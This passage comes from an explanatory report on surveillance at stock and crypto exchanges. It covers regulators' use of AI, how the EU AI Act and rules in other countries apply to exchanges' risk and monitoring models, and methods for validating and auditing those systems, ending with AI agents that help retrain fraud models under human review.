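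Outsiders can do some of the surveillance of Polymarket, a crypto-based exchange, because its trades appear on a public blockchain. Allen Sirolly and colleagues searched the network of trades for wallets that mostly opened and closed positions with one another, and estimated in 2025 that wash trading made up about a quarter of the exchange's volume over roughly three years, with a peak near 60% in one week. They had no confessions or account records to confirm individual cases, but the estimate is large enough to cast doubt on the reported volumes. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Adds New Detection Tools After Insider Bet Backlash* (2026) reports that Polymarket adopted a Chainalysis model in April 2026 to detect patterns that suggest inside knowledge. The announcement gave no error rates.

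### Regulators' own AI

Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, calls exchanges the "first line of defence" and his agency the second (FIA's *CFTC chief defends oversight*). The agency runs its own surveillance and reviews what exchanges do. In April 2026 Selig credited AI and automation with helping it cope with a 20% fall in staff since the end of fiscal 2024 (FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims*), although the agency's published AI inventory listed only three uses.

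Selig has said AI helps the CFTC decide where to investigate and when to subpoena a trader. *The US Is Using AI to Hunt Down Insider Trading on Polymarket* reports that the agency's tools include in-house systems, Chainalysis tracing software, and Nasdaq Smarts, a commercial program for detecting market abuse. The agency declined to give more specific examples. By October, Selig was saying the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

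In Britain, the head of the FCA said in October that AI agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists kept the difficult judgements. The FCA is considering this, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026).

To check an exchange independently, a regulator needs the raw orders, its own detection method and the alerts that the exchange closed. European regulators can demand order data from exchanges and the records, kept for five years, of cases that did not lead to a STOR. In the United States, the consolidated audit trail lets the SEC follow a trader across several stock exchanges, which no single exchange can do from its own book. The CFTC has weaker data on prediction markets. As Breen notes, an exchange currently has to supply information that identifies a trader only if it keeps it.

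A bigger problem is that regulators and exchanges sometimes use the same surveillance tools, so a regulator may repeat an exchange's mistakes. Both buy Nasdaq Smarts, and Chainalysis supplies both Polymarket and the CFTC.

Suppose a regulator confirms 50 cases of spoofing with its own system and then checks how many the exchange caught. If the exchange caught 30, its recall (the share of all spoofing that it detects) would be about 60%. This estimate assumes that the two systems tend to miss different cases. If both used the same program, the exchange might catch 45 of the 50, which would suggest a recall of 90% even if the program missed most of the spoofing in the market. A regulator could reduce this problem by including cases from other sources, such as tips and prosecutions. No regulator appears to have published such a comparison for any exchange.

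## Which AI rules reach exchange systems

The surveillance duties apply whether an exchange uses fixed rules or a model. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers only AI, and most of its duties apply only to uses that could seriously harm people. Few exchange systems fall into that group. Listing screens are outside these duties, market-abuse monitors almost always are, and ordinary money-laundering monitors probably are too. A customer risk score falls under them mainly if it also helps decide who gets a loan. Outside the EU, regulators have mostly issued guidance or relied on existing law.

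### How the AI Act sorts systems

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and produces outputs such as predictions or decisions (Scicluna, 2026, *The Role of Technology in Enhancing Financial Crime Prevention*). Its introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act therefore does not cover Marek's customer risk score of 40, which the exchange calculated under fixed rules, or a scenario that automatically blocks his withdrawal. The supervised model that ranks his alert is an AI system, even though it makes no decisions.

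The Act bans a few practices outright and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. The provider, which develops the system, must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. An exchange that builds its own model is both the provider and the deployer.

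A system is usually high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The list is closed and covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Listing, money-laundering checks and market surveillance are not on it. Critical infrastructure doesn't include stock exchanges, because the Act takes its list of digital infrastructure from another EU law, which puts trading venues under a separate heading that the Act leaves out.

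The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, is the most detailed reading of the list. Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of Annex III. A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never for a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them. A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess modules that work together as one system.

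The Commission's draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, describes the draft as the interpretation authorities will start from, so a firm that disagrees with it needs to record its reasons. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

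### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The delay did not affect the bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Most of the remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. They include a duty to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, which matters if an exchange uses a chatbot to question Marek about where his bitcoin came from. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines for the standards on high-risk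 systems. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

The high-risk duties will apply to systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments also clarify who can use this grace period. If an exchange retrains its model every month on new data alone, that probably doesn't count as a design change, but giving the model a new task, such as assessing borrowers, probably would.

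### A listing screen

A listing screen mainly evaluates a token or a company. Several Annex III categories cover only systems that evaluate natural persons, and the Commission's draft confirms that a tool meant only for assessing companies is outside them. Access to stocks and other securities is also not an essential service under the draft, so an investor who can't buy a rejected share has not lost access that the Act protects.

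Classification is harder when a model assesses the people behind the asset. MiCA requires an exchange to consider the record and reputation of a token's developers, and a model that rates the five named developers of Tern would be profiling them. But profiling makes a system high-risk only if the system already falls within a listed use, and no listed use covers vetting token developers. The high-risk duties therefore do not apply, even if a bad rating ruins an honest developer's project.

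### A customer risk score

The closest category for a customer risk score is point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness. The Commission understands this as the ability and willingness to pay what one owes. A laundering score measures the risk that a customer is laundering money, and that customer might repay every debt on time with money from a darknet market.

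But suppose the exchange also offers Marek a €5,000 cash loan, and one model produces both his laundering score and an estimate of whether he will repay. The European Commission would treat that system as high-risk because its two functions are linked and it is meant to do both. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* gives the same interpretation of the draft.

Two other forms of credit common at exchanges would fall outside the rule. The Commission does not regard margin credit, which customers use to trade with borrowed money, as an essential service. Loans secured by coins would also fall outside if the model evaluates only the coins, because it is then not evaluating the borrower.

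Point 5(b) has an exception for detecting financial fraud, for example with a tool that spots forged bank statements. DLA Piper (2026) asks how far this exception goes for financial firms, which have long used machine learning in money-laundering checks. The Commission says it does not cover those checks, because other EU law regulates them and they "are not related to financial fraud". That reasoning is a little odd, since a lot of laundered money comes from fraud. The Commission's position doesn't affect a pure laundering score, which was never within point 5(b), but it means the exchange can't use the exception to avoid the high-risk duties for the combined loan model.

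An exchange may also compare a new customer's selfie with their passport photo. The Act exempts systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be, so this step does not make the process high-risk. On the Commission's reading, the high-risk duties therefore do not apply to an ordinary customer risk score.

### A money-laundering monitor

Monitoring resembles police work, so the law-enforcement area of Annex III is the most plausible fit. Point 6(e) covers systems for profiling people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime, but only if they are used by or on behalf of a law-enforcement authority, or by EU bodies that support one. An exchange monitors its customers because the law requires it to, and it reports its own suspicions. Its position would be different if the police asked it to run its model over a list of suspects.

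In one of the Commission's examples, systems that find suspicious patterns in transactions are outside point 6(e), even if someone can link the transactions to people. But a system that also uses personal data to build individual profiles and assesses personal characteristics should be high-risk. Marek's alert combines the path of his bitcoin with his occupation and the age of his account, so a police system that did the same would be close to high-risk. The example belongs to the rules on law enforcement, though, and they do not make an exchange's system high-risk when the exchange is acting for itself. A compliance officer who read the example alone could easily conclude that they do, so the final guidelines ought to state whose systems the example covers.

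Recital 59, in the Act's introduction, states that the systems of financial intelligence units, which receive exchanges' reports, are not high-risk law-enforcement systems when the units carry out administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law. An exchange can argue that its own monitor, which does the preliminary work, should not face stricter rules than the unit's system. That is a sensible supporting argument, but the recital does not mention exchanges. The line between administrative analysis and law enforcement is also difficult for the units themselves. Ireland's unit is part of the police, and the Commission looks at what a body does rather than what it is called, so the same office could use one system for administrative analysis and another, high-risk one in a criminal investigation.

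The high-risk duties therefore probably do not apply to an exchange's ordinary monitoring system. *Managing AI risk in divergent regulatory landscape*, from the British banks' trade body UK Finance, also notes that the Act does not list these systems, but warns that the models are often complex and subjective. The classification will remain open to dispute at least until the Commission adopts its final guidelines.

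### A market-abuse monitor

No Annex III category mentions market abuse. A system that scores Ines's orders for signs of spoofing does not assess her credit. The law-enforcement area does not apply either, because the exchange is ordinarily a private company doing its own surveillance. Many market-abuse cases also end in administrative penalties, and the Commission excludes administrative offences from that area.

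Germany is a harder case because its law treats an exchange as a public institution and requires it to have a surveillance office, an organ of the exchange that investigates irregular trading. The office is probably best seen as a market supervisor that leaves criminal cases to prosecutors. Someone could still argue that its model is high-risk, because the Act's definition of a law-enforcement authority includes bodies that national law entrusts with public powers to detect criminal offences, and serious market manipulation is a crime.

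An exchange could also use the same software to monitor its own staff, for example to catch an employee who buys tokens before the exchange announces their listing. Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so this use might be high-risk. Surveillance of customers is not, so the high-risk duties do not apply to it.

### A ban that already applies

A system outside Annex III can still break one of the Act's bans. Article 5 prohibits using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or on personality traits. Shortly before this ban took effect, In Principle's *Monitoring fraud under the Artificial Intelligence Act* argued that the ban could call some standard financial practices into question, particularly monitoring for money-laundering risk.

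The European Commission partly agreed. Its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, apply the ban to private firms in some cases, including where the law requires a firm to assess people for money laundering. The guidelines give the example of a bank that screens its customers. The bank should use only the data that anti-money-laundering law specifies, which must be objective and verifiable, and people must assess and verify the predictions. If the bank complies with that law, the ban does not apply to it.

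If an exchange restricted Marek's account because a model scored him, from his age, nationality and address, as similar to past launderers, that would come close to the Commission's example of a prohibited system, in which the police predict terrorism from similar characteristics. A model that responds to the darknet deposit is much less likely to be prohibited because it relies on an actual event. The ban does not cover scores for companies, and it normally does not apply to a firm that profiles customers only to protect its own business.

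The ban has applied since February 2025, but the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which the guidelines cite for the bank's duties, does not apply until July 2027. Until then, an exchange presumably has to rely on the national law that the regulation will replace. The exchange would be wise to have a person review any restriction based on a model's score, even where national law does not clearly require it.

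### Whether financial rules are enough

The EU adopted the AI Act and its new anti-money-laundering rules in the same year, but the drafters seem to have coordinated little, according to *Combatting financial crime with AI* (Brewczyńska, 2026), a legal study from Tilburg University. Brewczyńska finds inconsistencies in basic matters, including how to apply the definition of an AI system, how to determine a system's risks, and what to call human oversight. She argues that, besides inconveniencing firms, the poor fit between the two regimes may reduce the human-rights protection that the AI Act offers.

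The two laws use three different terms for human involvement. High-risk systems need "human oversight", the ban on crime prediction exempts systems that support a "human assessment", and the anti-money-laundering regulation requires "meaningful human intervention" in some decisions about customers. One analyst's review of Marek's alert might satisfy all three standards, but it would not necessarily do so.

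"Risk" also means the danger that criminals will use the exchange in anti-money-laundering law, but the danger that a system will harm people's health, safety or rights in the AI Act. An exchange that lowers its alert threshold may reduce the first risk and increase the second, because it will catch more launderers but also delay more innocent customers. A supervisor needs to consider both risks to judge the change correctly.

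The opposing argument is that financial law already controls the risk and a second set of duties would mostly create paperwork. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the EBA found no contradiction and saw no need to issue new guidelines or revise its existing ones. Four days after the EBA published its factsheet, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that both documents favour proportionate implementation without unnecessary burden.

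The EBA compared the Act with laws on matters such as banks' risk management, record-keeping and computer incidents, while Brewczyńska compared it with anti-money-laundering law, so the EBA's finding does not refute hers. Most of the banking rules in the EBA's comparison do not apply to exchanges anyway.

A better argument for relying on financial rules is that they apply to a task whatever technology performs it. If a fixed rule wrongly blocks Marek's withdrawal, the AI Act doesn't help him, but anti-money-laundering law still governs the exchange's conduct. Financial supervisors can also ask about models without relying on the Act. Scicluna, who heads financial-crime compliance at Malta's regulator, expects firms to understand their AI systems and keep meaningful human oversight of them. His view matters in practice because several large crypto exchanges hold their EU licences in Malta.

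But financial rules mostly bind the exchange, while the Act's high-risk duties would also bind the company that sold it the model. An exchange that buys wallet scores may be unable to find out how the supplier tested them. If the scoring system were high-risk, even an American supplier would have to document the system's accuracy and give the exchange instructions for using it.

The Act is also inconsistent in the harms it covers. The Commission counts a bank account as an essential service, and losing one can hurt a person more than being refused a loan. Yet the Act treats a model that evaluates loan applicants as high-risk, but ordinarily not one that leads a bank to close a customer's account over suspected money laundering. The EU could add such systems to the high-risk list, but that would also burden thousands of firms that already answer to a supervisor for the same decisions. Requiring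 suppliers to disclose their test results would address the most obvious gap with less burden.

### Rules and guidance outside the EU

Regulators elsewhere have written much shorter texts about AI in finance, and most of them leave some exchanges out.

| Place | Main text | Exchanges covered | Status | Adds a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Proposed guidelines, November 2025 | Stock, derivatives and crypto exchanges that the central bank supervises | Draft, and not legally binding if adopted | No strict duty, but an expected AI inventory and risk ratings |
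| India | Securities regulations, February 2025 | Stock and derivatives exchanges | Final and binding | Yes, express responsibility for AI output |
| Hong Kong | Circular on language models, November 2024 | Licensed crypto platforms | Final; sets expectations under existing law | Mostly detail, such as validation of language models |
| UK | No AI-specific financial rules | All, under existing rules | Existing law binds | No |
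| United States | Derivatives regulator's staff advisory, December 2024 | Derivatives exchanges | Final but not binding | No |

Singapore's proposed guidelines are the broadest. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed that every financial institution keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The last criterion would distinguish a model that closes alerts on its own from one that sorts them for an analyst. Boards and senior managers would oversee the process, and institutions would have twelve months to adapt. An exchange would not commit an offence by ignoring the guidelines, but the authority considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when assessing the firm's risk.

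India's rule is much shorter and has more force. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) made the firms it regulates, including stock exchanges, solely responsible for the output of their AI tools, for the security of investors' data and for compliance with the law. This applies whether an exchange built or bought the tool, and however little it uses it. Exchanges were already answerable for their own surveillance, so the rule's main effect is to stop them from blaming a supplier. Since 2019, exchanges have also had to tell SEBI regularly which AI and machine-learning systems they use, which is arguably more useful to a supervisor. In June 2025 SEBI also proposed guidelines on testing and monitoring. None of this applies to India's crypto exchanges, which SEBI does not regulate.

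The circular from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission covers only language models. The Commission expects licensed firms to make senior managers responsible for the models, validate them before use, monitor them afterwards and check outside suppliers. It treats using them to give clients investment advice as high-risk and expects a person to check the output before the client sees it. The circular applies to crypto trading platforms because they hold the relevant licences, but the company that runs Hong Kong's stock exchange has a different legal status. Even for a crypto platform, the circular fits a customer chatbot better than an agent that reviews alerts internally, and it does not apply to a supervised model or a fixed scenario.

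Britain has chosen not to write special rules for AI. The FCA argues that its existing requirements on governance, systems and accountability are flexible enough to cover it. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA's case is also weaker for exchanges than for banks, because it relies heavily on a regime that makes named senior managers answerable for parts of a firm's business, and that regime has not covered recognised investment exchanges. The split with the EU also creates practical difficulties for firms. According to UK Finance, many institutions run differently configured versions of the same monitoring software in different countries, and firms are reassessing their governance as the rules diverge.

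The United States has no federal law on AI in finance. In December 2024 the CFTC's staff reminded derivatives exchanges and other firms that existing duties apply when they use AI, including for market surveillance, but added no new duties. The SEC proposed rules in 2023 on conflicts of interest in predictive technology and withdrew them in June 2025. The rules would have covered brokers and investment advisers, not exchanges. In October 2024 New York's Department of Financial Services told the firms it supervises, including licensed crypto exchanges, how to handle cybersecurity risks from AI, but said it was imposing no new requirements.

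An American exchange's model must therefore meet the same general standards as its fixed rules. This avoids the EU's arguments over categories, but no AI-specific financial rule requires the exchange to tell a supervisor that the model exists. A reporting duty like India's from 2019 would fill that gap with little effort and work equally well in Britain.

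## Validation, audit and control of changes

Most laws that apply to an exchange's systems require those systems to work and leave the exchange to prove that they do. Part of the proof comes from validation, in which people independent of a model's builders test whether it works as intended and suits its use. The natural order is to check the data first, then the code, the model, the threshold and the handling of alerts. A model cannot flag a transaction that never reaches it, so a validator who starts with the model may spend weeks testing it when the fault is missing data.

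### Missing data and faulty code

The British bank Metro introduced automated transaction monitoring in 2016 with a fault in the data feed. Transactions made on the day a customer opened an account never reached the monitoring system, according to Hickman & Rose's *Metro Bank*. CMS's *FCA* reports that the bank failed to adequately monitor more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion. Staff found the fault almost three years later, in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to another system, according to the regulator's final notice (FCA's *Metro Bank plc* (2024)). Mishcon de Reya adds that less senior staff had recognised the problem in 2017 and 2018 but could not get anyone above them to act. An exchange could easily have the same fault, and its machine-learning model would then miss transactions just as Metro's system did.

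Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions* identifies the control that Metro lacked, a reconciliation between the database that supplied transactions and the system that monitored them. Suppose an exchange's ledger contains 1,000,000 transactions for Tuesday and its monitor received 999,200. The missing 800 may only be delayed. But if a breakdown by account age shows that all 800 came from accounts opened that day, the exchange has found a fault like Metro's by Wednesday morning. It should also compare total values, because a feed can deliver every transaction with the amount left blank.

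The comparison must use the original records, since an intermediate database may have lost some of them. For a crypto exchange, the blockchain is an unusually good original record of part of the business, because it lists every transfer into and out of the exchange's wallets and nobody at the exchange can edit it. It does not list trades between customers, which the exchange records only in its own books.

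Once the data arrive, a tester can check the code by inserting invented transactions with a known correct result. The darknet scenario that could flag Marek's withdrawal has a 25% threshold and a one-day limit, so the tester would insert deposits at 24%, 25% and 26%, and withdrawals after 23 and 25 hours. The deposit at exactly 25% would reveal whether the programmer had written "more than" instead of "at least". Inserting test addresses might also have exposed the faults in Coinbase Europe's five address-matching rules before an external review found them.

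A model has no such exact answers, but a tester can still check that its score moves in the right direction. If the darknet share rises from 10% to 60% and nothing else changes, Marek's score should not fall. Testers should also run each seeded case all the way from the customer's account to the analyst's queue, because a rule that works on the programmer's computer may still fail to deliver its alerts.

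### Testing the model

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes model testing in detail. It is written for banks, but the methods work equally well for an exchange. Validators assess whether the model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it after launch.

Part of assessing a model's design is checking whether each signal will exist when the model needs it. Suppose the builders of the model that scored Marek's alert had included "account frozen" as a signal. In the training data, frozen accounts would often have ended in a report, so the model would look very accurate. But analysts freeze an account after becoming suspicious, so the signal would almost always be missing from a new alert. A validator can catch this by asking when each field is filled in, which requires knowledge of the exchange's procedures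 more than of machine learning.

Testing a model on later data catches other weaknesses. For example, the builders might train it on cases up to June and test it on cases from July to December. This is closer to live use than a random split because launderers change their methods. The regulators also accept comparison with other models as evidence when the theory behind a model is hard to assess.

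Comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes is much harder in money-laundering detection than in lending, where the bank eventually learns who repaid. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a thesis written with model validators at the Dutch bank Rabobank, describes such back-testing as difficult or even impossible for many monitoring models. Instead, analysts usually read a sample of transactions from each side of the threshold.

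### Sampling below the threshold

To estimate what the system misses, suppose a validator draws 300 unalerted transactions at random and an experienced analyst finds none suspicious. If a share *p* of all unalerted transactions were suspicious, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The validator can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of unalerted transactions are suspicious. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases quickly gives the same bound.

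A miss rate of 1% still means 10,000 missed cases per million unalerted transactions. To lower the upper bound on the miss rate to 0.1%, the exchange would need to review about 3,000 cases and find none suspicious. At twenty minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, compared with 100 hours for the 300 cases that give a bound of 1%. If one of those 300 is suspicious, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The bound is more useful when the exchange converts it into recall. In the earlier example of a million transactions, the system caught 4,050 suspicious ones and left 976,040 transactions without an alert.

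| Clean cases in the sample | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses it allows | Lowest recall it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 9,760 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 2,930 | 58% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 980 | 81% |

That system missed 450 suspicious transactions and had a recall of 90%. A sample of 300 would have contained none of the missed transactions 87% of the time, but it could not have distinguished this system from one that catches less than a third of suspicious transactions.

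*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) provides a more worrying example, using simulated data in which the true answers are known. On about 1.43 million test transactions, one model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, a precision of 89%. But it missed 1,633 laundering transactions, or 96% of the total. A validator who drew 300 unalerted transactions at random would have had a 71% chance of finding no laundering. The paper's simple fixed rules caught 525 laundering transactions, about eight times as many as the model, but raised roughly 150,000 alerts. An exchange that judged the two systems by precision, or by a clean sample of 300, would not know how much laundering the model missed.

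Random samples are inefficient when misses are rare, so validators also look where misses are likely. A common method is to lower the threshold slightly and review the additional alerts. The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, a 2024 paper by an association of large banks, argues that small changes, such as 10%, are unlikely to produce meaningful results and that the review is better used to try out entirely new models. For example, if a second model, built differently, picks out 2,000 of the unalerted transactions and analysts find 45 suspicious ones in a random 300 of them, the 15% rate suggests about 300 misses among the 2,000. This finds far more laundering per hour of review than a random sample of all unalerted transactions, but it gives no bound on the number of misses among the other 974,040, so the exchange needs both kinds of sample.

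Another test checks whether customers have learned where the threshold is. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) examined whether a bank's customers were splitting payments to stay under a confidential alert threshold. It found no sign of this, and the distribution of payments did not change when the bank moved the threshold. In simulations, the method could detect splitting when as few as 0.1–0.5% of transactions were involved. An exchange could look for a cluster of deposits just under its own threshold, such as deposits with 24% darknet money. A cluster would show that some customers knew the threshold, but not whether the threshold was set at the right level.

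Choosing a threshold takes repeated samples. Vis used simulated data to compare five ways of searching for a suitable threshold, and recommended bisection, which starts in the middle of the range and discards half of what remains after each sample. With twenty possible thresholds, this takes about five samples instead of up to twenty. The exchange has to decide in advance what miss rate it will tolerate, and senior managers should make that decision rather than statisticians.

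### Alert handling and the people who check

A well-placed threshold achieves little if analysts close alerts carelessly. The exchange can reconcile alerts the way it reconciles transactions. If the system raised 2,000 alerts last week and the case files contain decisions on 1,960, someone has to find the other 40. The exchange can also give a second analyst a sample of closed alerts without the first analyst's conclusions, then compare their conclusions.

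Banks usually divide the checking among three groups, which Vis describes as the business, compliance and audit. The business runs the monitoring, compliance independently checks it, and audit checks both. Examiners from the supervisory authority may then repeat some of the work.

| Who | Main checks | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Code, seeded cases, tests on later data | Code, training data and past outcomes |
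| Independent validator | Design, threshold, samples of unalerted cases | The same, with raw transactions and the ability to run the model |
| Internal auditor | Whether validation was rigorous and staff corrected the faults | Test results, change records, closed alerts, and raw data for spot checks |
| Outside examiner | Whether the exchange meets its duties | Any of this material, and the staff responsible |

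The Federal Reserve's guidance calls for "effective challenge" from people with enough expertise and independence to criticise a model and enough standing to get it changed. Under the guidance, validation is judged by its rigour rather than by where the validators sit in the organisation. That helps a small exchange that cannot afford a separate validation department, but a validator whose bonus depends on a timely launch is not very independent. The guidance also calls for internal auditors to assess validation without repeating it. This saves work, but an auditor who never looks at raw transactions has to trust the validator's data, and the problem at Metro was in the data.

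Validation, audit and change control are harder when an outside supplier provides the model. A company that sells wallet scores may refuse to disclose its code, data or methods. The guidance still expects a bank to learn how a bought model works and to check its performance. An exchange could send the supplier a mix of ordinary addresses and addresses whose owners it knows from court records or its own test purchases, then check the results for the known ones. This would measure recall on the known addresses, which may not be typical of the rest.

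### Replacing an old system

Before an exchange switches to a new model, it can run past transactions through it. Testing only on reported cases favours the old system, because that system flagged most of them. The Wolfsberg Group suggests studying reports that came from other sources, such as referrals from front-line staff, since the automated monitoring may have missed these cases. Police requests can serve the same purpose.

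A test that replays past deposits through a new model must use only information that the exchange had on the day of each deposit. Blockchain-analysis companies keep identifying new criminal wallets, so if a tester replays last year's deposits with this year's wallet scores, the model will seem to spot laundering that nobody could have recognised at the time.

Parallel running lets an exchange compare two systems on the same live transactions while only the old one affects customers. Over eight weeks, the old system might raise 2,000 alerts and the new one 1,200, with 900 in common. Of the 1,100 that only the old system raised, analysts find 22 suspicious. Of the 300 that only the new one raised, they find 30. The new system catches eight more cases with 800 fewer alerts, but it misses 22 that the old one caught. Someone should read those 22 before the exchange switches. The exchange can reasonably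 accept the loss if the cases have nothing in common, but if they are all payments from one fraud scheme, it should keep an old rule for that scheme.

The Wolfsberg Group wants regulators to reject parallel running during such transitions, and also criticises the demand that a new system catch every case the old one reported. The second criticism is fair, because a bank that insists on keeping every past report also keeps most of its false alarms. But the case against any parallel running is weak. In this example, analysts had to read the old system's 2,000 alerts anyway, so the comparison added only 300 alerts, or about 100 hours of work, plus the expense of operating two systems for eight weeks. Neither replay nor parallel running can reveal laundering that both systems miss and nobody else reports.

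In its second statement, the Wolfsberg Group (2025) addressed how firms should adopt new tools. RegTech Analyst's *Wolfsberg calls for smarter suspicious activity monitoring* reports that the group recommends combining fixed rules with supervised and unsupervised models and spending less on validating outdated tools. An exchange that follows this advice would still have to test the combination, because one part can discard what another flagged.

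### Which rules bind exchanges

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011, was the standard American text on testing models until 17 April 2026. On that date the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the guidance described above, and withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering compliance. SR 26-2 is mainly for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and ignoring it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, though a bank can still face action for unsafe practices or breaking the law.

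SR 26-2 does not bind exchanges as such. The OCC, the national bank regulator, addressed its notice of the same guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to national banks and federal savings associations, so it would apply to a crypto company only through a bank charter. Many exchanges may adopt the methods voluntarily, and their banks may ask them to.

Even at a bank, many of the tools that monitor transactions fall outside the guidance. Its definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and the 25% scenario is probably such a rule. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language-model agent that drafts a closing note on Marek's alert. The guidance does cover the supervised model that scored the alert at 0.31. The agencies still expect banks to find suitable controls for the excluded tools. CRA's *Model Risk Management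 Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that, as of July, the agencies were planning a request for information on generative and agentic AI.

New York's monitoring rule, Part 504, is binding. *Section 504.2* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations applies it to state-chartered banks and trust companies, branches of foreign banks, cheque cashers and licensed money transmitters, so a BitLicense alone does not bring an exchange under it. Nixon Peabody's *NYDFS issues new guidance to NY virtual currency industry regarding blockchain analytics* (2022) explains that crypto trust companies, and BitLicense holders that also have a money transmitter licence, must certify their monitoring every year.

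Section 504.3 of the same New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires a firm to test its programme from end to end, before and after launch, including the data mapping, scenario logic, model validation and output where relevant. The firm must have written procedures that set out how alerts are investigated and who decides what to report. It must also control, report and audit changes, and document any part of the programme that needs material improvement and the plan for fixing it.

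According to CRISIL's summary of the form, the board or a senior officer then certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complies. The state enforced this requirement in August 2022, when Robinhood Crypto agreed to a $30 million penalty that also covered cybersecurity failures, according to Clifford Chance's *NYDFS flexes enforcement muscle* (2022). Robinhood had been monitoring transactions manually. Steptoe's *DFS's first enforcement action against a blockchain company* reports that the company certified compliance even though an affiliate's head of anti-money-laundering had acknowledged that it did not comply.

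*Section 200.15* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations separately requires every BitLicense holder to have the programme's compliance and effectiveness independently tested at least once a year, and to send the findings to the state. The testers can be employees, provided they do not design, install, maintain or operate the programme. New York also expects independent testing to cover listing and delisting. Barnes & Thornburg notes that an exchange may not materially change its listing policy without the state's written approval. Baker McKenzie counted 33 firms under the listing guidance in 2023, including Gemini and Robinhood.

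For stock exchanges, the European surveillance rule, Regulation 2016/957, requires an annual audit and internal review of detection systems, and written records of any changes. In the United States, the SEC's Regulation SCI covers the technology of securities markets, including surveillance systems. Objective reviewers must examine most of these systems every year, and surveillance systems at least once every three years, depending on the risk. Exchanges must also send the SEC quarterly reports of material changes to their systems. But Regulation SCI is about reliability and security, so a stable surveillance system could pass review even if it missed most spoofing.

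| Rule | Exchanges it binds | Testing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | None as such; guidance for banks | Validation as good practice |
| New York, Part 504 | Crypto exchanges with a trust charter or money transmitter licence | End-to-end tests and annual certification |
| New York, Section 200.15 | All BitLicense holders | Independent test of compliance and effectiveness every year |
| EU and UK, Regulation 2016/957 | Stock and derivatives exchanges | Annual audit and internal review |
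| United States, Regulation SCI | Stock exchanges | Review of reliability and security, at least every three years for surveillance systems |

### Approving a model that keeps changing

A model that retrains every month changes slightly each time, even if its code, purpose and threshold stay the same, whereas a fixed rule remains as validated until somebody edits it. If validation takes four weeks, the exchange is always using either an unvalidated version of the model or one that is a month out of date.

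*Automating Risk Model Retrain Loop with Agentic Skills*, by Deng, Li and Zhou, describes how Coinbase uses AI agents to shorten the retraining of models that score activity for fraud. These models can trigger an additional identity check or a manual review. Each retraining cycle used to take engineers several days. One agent now gathers confirmed frauds that the model missed and looks for what they have in common. Another searches the exchange's stored data for signals that the model does not yet use and ranks them. A third trains a baseline model, runs about 24 variants in parallel and tabulates the results.

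A person reviews the output of each stage before the next begins, and the agents cannot put a model into live use. This limit is sensible because a bad model affects customers once it is live, while a bad training run wastes computing time. The early stages need checking too. The engineers found that database queries written by language models often failed at first because they joined tables incorrectly. An incorrect join that produces no error message could be worse, since it would pass a misleading set of frauds to the later stages.

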